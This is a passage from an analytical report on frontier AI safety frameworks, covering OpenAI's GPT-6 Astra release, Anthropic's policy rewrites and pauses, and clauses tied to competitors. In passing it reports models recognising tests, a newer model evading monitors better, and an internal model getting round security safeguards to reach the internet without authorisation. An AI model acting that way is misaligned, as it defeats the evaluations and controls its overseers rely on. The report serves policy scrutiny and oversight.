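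OpenAI treats a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a backup, so it was willing to accept less reliable monitoring when behaviour had improved. That decision is defensible, but much of the evidence for the improvement comes from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

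The system card also partly identifies who made the decision, which OpenAI had not disclosed in its August and September posts. An internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The public version of the report is a summary that omits details useful to attackers. The statement about the decision does not show whether the SAG attached conditions or how its members weighed the problems with monitoring.

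OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a limited set of organisations would get access that day and all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI placed tighter restrictions only on advanced cyber work, which it opened first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

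### Whether OpenAI should have halted development

OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. When it made this promise in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have reached Critical, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. Two weeks later, it declared that Astra was Critical and was safe enough to release.

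On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop developing Astra until it had written a Critical standard into the framework. It did not stop. Smaller training runs continued throughout the second half of August, and the largest resumed before the end of the month. The strict reading fits the purpose of the clause, because a company that keeps working while it writes the missing standard can set that standard to match whatever protection it has managed to build.

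OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt did not apply before 1 September, because it covers a model that has reached Critical and the company had until then said only that it could not rule this out. The clause also does not require the standard to appear in the framework, so OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards in August, when it set the new requirements for Astra's isolation, encryption and monitoring. In its 1 September post, the company said that safeguards at this level must prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

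These are goals, though, and outsiders cannot use them to tell whether a particular set of protections is adequate. OpenAI also announced the rating and the adequacy of the safeguards together, so there was no public period in which the duty to halt clearly applied. It partly followed the clause's purpose by stopping its riskiest work first and resuming under better controls. But it loosened the commitment as written, because it treated a promise to stop as a promise to slow down and add protection.

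OpenAI slowed down again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If this happened under the controls introduced in August, those controls had a serious gap.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cyber capability. It was the first model with a High rating for self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the self-improvement rating but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment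 checks to be enough "if it mattered most". He argued that chain-of-thought monitoring would soon have little value in the cases that matter, and that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix this.

Mowshowitz's objection identifies a weakness in the word "sufficiently". OpenAI can approve each model by comparing it with the last one it approved, so if monitoring gets slightly worse each time, the company may never see a clear point at which to stop.

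### Mythos Preview and the classifier gap

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave access only to selected organisations, then released a model of the same class for general use in June.

The restriction was probably voluntary, because Anthropic's policy at the time contained no general duty to hold back a dangerous model. Keeping the model from most customers gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool, and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. A sceptic could reply that about two months is very little time to repair the world's software, and that Anthropic also chose who got early access. Anthropic still held back general access for much longer than OpenAI later did with Astra, which went from a few organisations to all paying users in days.

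A decision to release a model also assumes that its safeguards will work as described. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap of about eleven months in its classifiers, the kind of automated filter it had added with Claude Opus 4. If a company approves a model because of such filters and they are not working, the public has less protection than the company intended, however careful the original judgment was.

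Anthropic's gap was more a failure to carry out a safeguard than a use of discretion, but it weakens the case for trusting a company's own assessment. OpenAI promises to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. That review depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Anthropic's gap lasted most of a year. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, since outsiders would have struggled to discover it from the public product.

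### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced four measures to slow the company down. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that this pause was meant to let safety and security keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve its successors.

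*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows both its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it.

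Anthropic's framework required none of the four measures, which Amodei (2026) calls "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In February, the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and meeting its AI research threshold on 10 November did not oblige it to stop. The delay may still help it carry out the security work planned for that threshold.

The measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them without amending its policy, a step that would need the board's approval. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. He also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that also depends entirely on the company's own judgment.

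Amodei defends slowing down without stopping as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a leading company can show that careful practices are possible and press rivals to copy them, for instance by recruiting people who care about safety. In his view, if Anthropic stopped, it would lose that influence, and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He admits a tension in this strategy, because a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument supports a delay that rivals might copy, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to keep any delay short enough to stay in the lead.

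The four measures address different dangers. Pausing general releases keeps new models away from outside attackers but doesn't limit their use inside Anthropic, where they could speed up AI research or act against instructions. The delayed internal deployment and the 14-day wait address those internal risks. Postponing pretraining affects both dangers, but only from the time the next model would otherwise have been ready.

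The wait in Anthropic's trial is 14 days per model, while Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The trial also gives Anthropic a new discretionary decision, because it has to judge which models advance the frontier.

Critics had reason to doubt how much Anthropic was giving up. The announcement was its first major public decision about a model since its shares began trading that month, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that it was not a safe AI company. A public delay was a convenient answer to that pressure. Anthropic had also published the system card for its newest model only three weeks earlier, so a short pause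 in releases may have lost it few sales.

The rise in the share price is weak evidence about motive, since investors may have been reacting to something else, and a delay can help a company's reputation and still reduce risk. Moving more than 100 employees away from building models is stronger evidence of commitment, because it is expensive and harder to reverse than an announcement. The November measures were stricter than the framework required.

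The size of the tightening depends on whether Anthropic extends the delay in January. It may do so if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Its framework sets no test for when pretraining may begin, so Anthropic, which wants the next model, will also decide whether it has done enough to start building it.

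## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Amodei argues against stopping AI development altogether, partly because he expects other developers to continue. Several companies have written similar reasoning into their safety frameworks, in clauses that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its own required safeguards, while Anthropic's can require it to delay.

### Absolute and marginal risk

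Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on all developers' models together, so a company that pauses to build protections may achieve little if others go ahead without them. Anthropic argues that such a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and more careful developers could no longer do useful safety research.

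This argument depends on the difference between absolute risk (the total chance of harm) and marginal risk (the amount one model adds to a baseline). Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% without help from AI. Company A releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which adds 2 percentage points. Five more companies, B to F, then release equally capable models. Because many attackers can already use A's model, each adds only 0.5 points with weak safeguards. With strong safeguards, any of the six models would add 0.1 points.

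| Companies with strong safeguards | Calculation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + (5 × 0.5) | 5.5% |
| B only | 1 + 2 + 0.1 + (4 × 0.5) | 5.1% |
| B to F | 1 + 2 + (5 × 0.1) | 3.5% |
| All six | 1 + (6 × 0.1) | 1.6% |

If B alone keeps strong safeguards, the total risk falls only from 5.5% to 5.1%, so B can fairly say that its restraint makes little difference. But C, D, E and F can say the same, and if all five act on the argument, together they add 2.5 percentage points, more than A added. The argument also becomes easier to make with each release, because the half-point each company adds is a smaller share of the risk that already exists. It is a sixth of the 3% before B's launch and a tenth of the 5% before F's.

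A small marginal risk can still be serious. If the attack would kill 5,000 people, B's decision to use weak safeguards adds 20 expected deaths a year (0.4% × 5,000).

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), calls this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. The brief distinguishes it from a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

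The brief also explains why a second dangerous model usually adds some risk. It would add no misuse risk only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both together. Someone planning an attack may just use the best-known chatbot. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people exposed. The claim that a second model adds no risk is weakest for models that escape human control, because each model brings its own chance of disaster. Two models with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of about 2%, even before they interact.

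### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first framework had no competitor clause. The company added one when it rewrote the document in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

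OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers only to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. OpenAI would find it very hard to confirm anything about a competitor's unreleased model, so in practice the clause probably applies only after a release.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival's filters stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 25% and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk would have to rule out such a large drop, but the framework gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk. Company B could argue that its 0.4 points were not meaningful, and a critic could cite the 20 lives to argue that they were.

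OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions don't apply to this review, so the SAG could accept somewhat weaker protection because a similar model was already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce the adjustment. This provision is probably more important than the clause, because the SAG can use it at every major release.

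### Anthropic's move from an exception to a general rule

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained only a narrow exception. According to Williams and colleagues, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to press the US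 government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could lower its safeguards before a rival passed the threshold, and it did not promise to remain safer than the rival.

In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the exception along with the general duty that had made it necessary, which was to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever others did. It kept a set of plans that it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, such as maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse. It turned the more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Appendix A of the policy lists when competitors' conduct would lead Anthropic to act on them.

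| Situation in Appendix A | What Anthropic must know | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
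| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These provisions can make Anthropic more cautious, which OpenAI's clause cannot do for OpenAI. For instance, if OpenAI's new monitoring of training runs proved significantly better than Anthropic's at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to try to catch up.

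But the duties to delay don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which only some developers are careful. The first duty doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because a single careless competitor is enough to cancel it.

Anthropic's finding in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold made this a practical question, because the finding rested on future models, which might soon count as "highly capable". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month with a High rating for self-improvement. That rating has a lower threshold than Anthropic's, but it would have made it hard to show that no competitor was close. Appendix A probably did not require the delays that Anthropic announced at the end of the month, but since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may take cautionary action in other circumstances and would "strongly consider"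 a pause.

The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it is unsure what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay under the same uncertainty.

### Marginal risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Appendix A covers when Anthropic must slow down. Separate rules apply when the company wants to cite other developers' models as a reason to go ahead.

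If Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are creating a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and it relies partly on a marginal risk analysis, it must also use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The company must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

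The four required discussions, and the approval that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give when the marginal argument plays a major role, are stronger procedural checks than OpenAI's clause provides, since OpenAI's directors need not approve an adjustment in advance. But the discussions are required only if Anthropic first concludes that the industry-wide risk is high. If it judged that risk to be moderate, it could rely on rivals' models without them. Anthropic has separately promised to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal contribution is limited. Readers of the Risk Report should therefore be able to see Anthropic's figures, or at least its judgments, for both absolute and marginal risk.

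### Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept narrower provisions.

Under the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind considers other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it judges the marginal risk from releasing its own to be "likely low". It doesn't promise to verify this comparison rigorously, disclose that it relied on it or stay safer than the other developer. Rivals' models are only one factor in the decision, along with the effectiveness of Google DeepMind's own safeguards and the scale of the release.

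Google DeepMind can also accept weaker protection for its model weights than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds that of similar models. This is reasonable when anyone can download an equally capable model, because a thief would gain little by stealing Google's. It is less reasonable when the other model's weights are private but poorly guarded, because a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another target. For models that could speed up AI research, Google DeepMind's listed factors for judging deployment safeguards don't include a comparison with rivals. That makes sense, because each uncontrolled model adds to the total risk.

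Other companies have considered competitors earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could say that the scenario could have occurred with the other's model, and neither model would meet the test. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model offers material help beyond existing tools and public research, which could include other models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem in biology by using fixed baselines that exclude recent chatbots.

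In April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework starts from the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors at six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025. xAI was not among the six. It has since issued a new version of its framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026), which uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

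### Who judges the evidence about competitors

Nobody outside the company has to agree that the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, the decision would go from the SAG to the chief executive or a designee, as usual. Anthropic's policy doesn't say who judges whether evidence is "clear" or "strong", so the question would probably fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

Companies' information about their rivals would mostly be public. A company can read a rival's system cards, test its released products and try to break their filters. Companies also sometimes cooperate. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint model evaluation exercise. None of this reveals much about a model that a rival will "soon develop", which is what Anthropic needs to know under Appendix A.

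Williams and colleagues divide the assessment into three steps. A company must determine that a competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Mistakes are likely at each step. Anthropic could not establish whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a biological threshold, so judging a competitor's model would be harder still. Some safeguards are secret for security reasons, and others, such as checks before release, can't be detected from a model's answers. A company that overlooks them will underestimate how careful its competitor is. It also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because safeguards take time and money.

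Legal duties may limit what a company can do with its conclusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the European Union, has no competitor clause. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, well below the level of harm in the Preparedness Framework, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Lowering a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework would therefore not excuse OpenAI from its commitments under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Williams and colleagues say the EU code seems to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to secure its own, but they find it unclear whether companies may use competitors to justify weaker safeguards against other risks.

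### Whether companies have used these clauses

OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment under its clause, so a formal use should be visible. Its August 2026 post on slowing the development of Astra, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, contains no such announcement. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and its own evidence about Astra, and did not cite competitors' conduct. It was adding safeguards at the time, so it did not need the clause. The SAG may still have considered competitors' models when it reviewed Astra for release, as it is supposed to do under the framework, but OpenAI would not have had to disclose how much they influenced the review.

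Anthropic's published log of policy changes lists no use of the company's old exception. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

Expectations about rivals have nevertheless had a large effect on Anthropic's policy. The company cites the collective action problem as its reason for the February 2026 rewrite, in which it gave up its unconditional promise. The old exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if a particular competitor had passed a threshold without protections or was about to. Anthropic thought such a situation was likely, so it changed the general rule for every future case, which loosened the commitment more than using the exception once would have. The exception also required Anthropic to identify the danger a rival posed before using it, whereas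 the company could amend the policy based on a prediction about the industry.

### The dispute over competitor clauses

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it. Goldman and Kahn (2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) report that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the updated framework and for its clearer risk categories, but this doesn't imply that they endorsed the clause.

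Tegmark and Marcus identified a real incentive, but neither addressed the four conditions in the comments that Goldman and Kahn quote. If OpenAI kept to all four, it could not simply copy a careless rival. The GovAI brief makes a more careful case against the practice. It accepts that dropping a precaution seems reasonable when the precaution no longer makes the world appreciably safer, but argues that companies can rarely know when this is true, and that the total risk may grow even if every company judges its own share correctly. It points out that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

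They also warn companies about legal liability. If a worker develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have caused the disease anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners responsible. An AI company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it because of a rival could find it especially hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

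Defenders reply that ignoring competitors also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed historical standard is consistent and clear but could handicap developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI presents its promise to stay more protective as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic writes that the commitments in Appendix A may help to avoid one, to the extent that other developers also prioritise safety and invest in showing that they do. Without such a provision, a company might have to either break its own framework or leave frontier development to companies that never had one.

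That reply is strongest when the safeguard is a long pause, which could make a company lose its position and its influence over the others. It is much weaker for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. A company can keep such a filter and remain competitive, and Anthropic's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of its rivals is based on that assumption. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so staying careful may hurt a company less than the reply implies. A clause limited to pauses and other very burdensome measures would address most of the defenders' concern, but OpenAI's applies to any safeguard that its framework requires for a High or Critical model.

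## How Anthropic has rewritten its policy

Anthropic's change log lists eight amendments to its policy since September 2023 and no use of the policy's old competitor exception. The most important amendment came in February 2026, when the company removed its commitment to pause.

### The amendment clause

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

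The clause specifies who must approve a change but does not limit what the change may do. The board can adopt a new version without finding that it is at least as protective as the old one, even if the trustees object. The board also does not have to wait before a change takes effect or ask for public comment.

Anthropic also no longer commits to giving the public advance notice of policy changes. In version 2.2, it promised publication "before any changes take effect", but version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day. Under the older wording, outsiders could object to an amendment before it applied, although they could not block it.

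In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It published the first four versions over 20 months and the latest five in less than five months. Version 3.4 appears to be the most recent. Anthropic also changed its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document, in October 2026.

| Version | Main change | Direction | Reason |
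|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (19 September 2023) | First policy | Starting point | There was no earlier text |
| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | Six months between routine assessments, up from three | Loosening | Improvements can go untested for longer |
| 2.0 | An argument that the model is far from the threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Both | Anthropic can choose its tests, but doubt counts against it |
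| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Loosening | Reaching it no longer requires ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers | Loosening | Anthropic promises less protection |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Tightening | The policy covers another danger |
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | Anthropic can build a model before writing the tests for its successors |
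| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightening | The policy covers stronger attackers |
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Loosening | Anthropic promises less protection against theft |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Public goals and industry recommendations replace the duty to pause | Loosening | Anthropic may go ahead where it once had to stop |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Tightening | Anthropic must explain its overall view of the risks |
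| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Clearer definition of doubled AI progress, and a statement that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Clarifying | Anthropic says it had meant this already, though the definition is harder to meet on one reading of the old text |
| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | The LTBT can request outside reviews | Tightening | The trustees can get independent advice |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Both, but mostly loosening | A model must be able to do more, though the weapon can be less destructive |
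| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Steady overall progress cannot meet the AI research threshold | Loosening | The threshold is harder to meet |
| 3.4 | A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier | Loosening | The report can leave out the newest models |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees see the full Risk Report, but Anthropic must disclose that each public redaction exists | Both | Staff can check less, and the public learns what is missing |

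The early versions extended the policy to new dangers while relaxing some of its requirements. Since version 2.1, most of the changes that clearly tightened the policy have been procedural.

### Version 2.0 and the four shortfalls

Anthropic published version 2.0 alongside a review of its first year under the policy. In the review, Anthropic admitted four cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements, and judged that each posed minimal risk.

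| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest round of tests three days late | The extra time produced better tests | It extended the interval from three months to six |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tests were stronger | It removed the ambiguity |
| It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | The risk of a large underestimate was low | It began tracking these gaps |
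| It did not design its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold safety buffer | Its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence | It replaced the number with informal estimates |

The missing techniques were probably the most serious shortfall. They included letting a model reason step by step before answering, and taking the best of several attempts. A test without them can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a good test that finishes three days late still gives the right answer. Anthropic fixed this shortfall mainly by changing its practice, but responded to the other three by changing the policy.

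Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. A three-day delay would justify a short grace period, but not doubling the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic's better argument for the longer interval was that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

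The calendar was one of two triggers for testing. Anthropic also had to test a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, and version 2.0 kept this trigger. The calendar trigger was meant to catch improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. The longer interval therefore applied to improvements that Anthropic measured in months because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

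The sixfold buffer had made the fourfold trigger safe. Suppose a test gives a warning when a model reaches 100 units of effective compute, and the real danger begins at 600. A model at 99 units passes, and its next test comes at 396 units (4 × 99), which is past the warning level but short of the danger. If the buffer is only twofold, the danger begins at 200 units, and the model can pass that point between tests. Anthropic was being honest about what it could measure when it dropped the number, but nobody could now use the policy to work out whether the tests were frequent enough.

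The move away from fixed tests loosened the policy in some ways, but it also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Under version 1.0, a model would need ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to autonomous replication. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. The company had to identify the most important ways the model could cause harm, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

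This rule gave Anthropic more freedom in choosing its evidence but made it responsible for removing doubt. In May 2025, the company made one of the most cautious decisions any company has made under a safety framework, using the rule to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

The change to autonomous replication was a clearer loosening. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to having ASL-3 security in place before it trained a model that showed early signs of this ability. Version 2.0 replaced this with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic would only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic said it had adopted the original threshold partly to have something in place while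 it learned more about the threat. That may be a good reason to revise a threshold, but its change log gave no evidence that the ability was less dangerous than it had thought.

Version 2.0 also changed what Anthropic would do if it discovered that a model already in use was more dangerous than its tests had suggested. Under version 1.0, the company would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. Under version 2.0, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk, and the chief executive and the RSO could approve temporary measures. A commenter in an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, thought the new provision seemed slightly worse. Its first step was weaker, because Anthropic no longer had to turn new customers away, but it was stricter if temporary measures failed, because the company then had to withdraw the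 model completely. Version 1.0 had let it keep serving existing customers with added safeguards.

### Version 2.1 and the missing next level

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before it first trained a model at the level below, such as defining the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. The company could not yet describe safeguards for models far beyond those it had, so it made this promise to ensure that it would "always have a set of safety guardrails" for its next model.

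Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3. It argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, since a model might be close to one threshold and far from another. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

The argument is a good reason to stop grouping thresholds into levels, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not write the tests for each threshold in advance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still required the company to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

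Dropping the promise mattered because Anthropic never finished defining the next level. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a later update. In February 2026, it wrote that its higher safety levels were still "largely undefined", and it replaced the system before defining them. Under the original promise, Anthropic would have had to write the ASL-4 tests before training its first ASL-3 model, while it still had a duty to pause.

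### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Anthropic described version 2.2 as a minor revision to a footnote. It took effect on 14 May 2025, days before the company activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to make it hard for most attackers to steal model weights. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, but the new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders.

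Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by an employee's access rather than skill. The term covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop these employees from stealing a model, although they were the best placed to do so. It still applied to an employee in another department who tried to break into those systems.

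Anthropic argued that stronger protection was unnecessary at this level. It mainly worried that many people might use an unguarded model to make a weapon. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal a model. For models that could automate AI research, the main danger was that the models would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

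This reasoning has a gap, because a single insider who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Few employees could do this, which makes such a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause.

The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before applying it. Under version 2.2, if the company had failed to meet the standard, it would have had to adopt temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those had failed too, it would have had to delete the model's weights, and it could not have trained another model as capable until it met the standard. The narrower wording made that outcome less likely, but this does not prove that Anthropic would have failed under the older wording. Its new controls included a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, which would also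 hinder a lone insider, so its security may have been better than the footnote required.

### What version 3.0 took away

Version 3.0 changed Anthropic's basic promise. Under version 2.2, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Under version 3.0, it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms for the world as a whole. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would probably fail the version 2.2 test however useful it was, but it could pass the version 3.0 test if Anthropic judged the benefits large enough.

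Under the current policy, if Anthropic's safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, the company must discuss the shortfall in its next Risk Report and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risk, but it does not have to stop. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes a firmer promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

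The rewrite also narrowed the policy's scope, a change that received less attention than the dropped pause. Version 1.0 defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.0, "catastrophic risk" generally means the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a danger that might need stronger safeguards and promised to keep testing for it, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.0 is about cyberattacks. Anthropic nevertheless restricted Claude Mythos Preview less than two months later because of its hacking ability.

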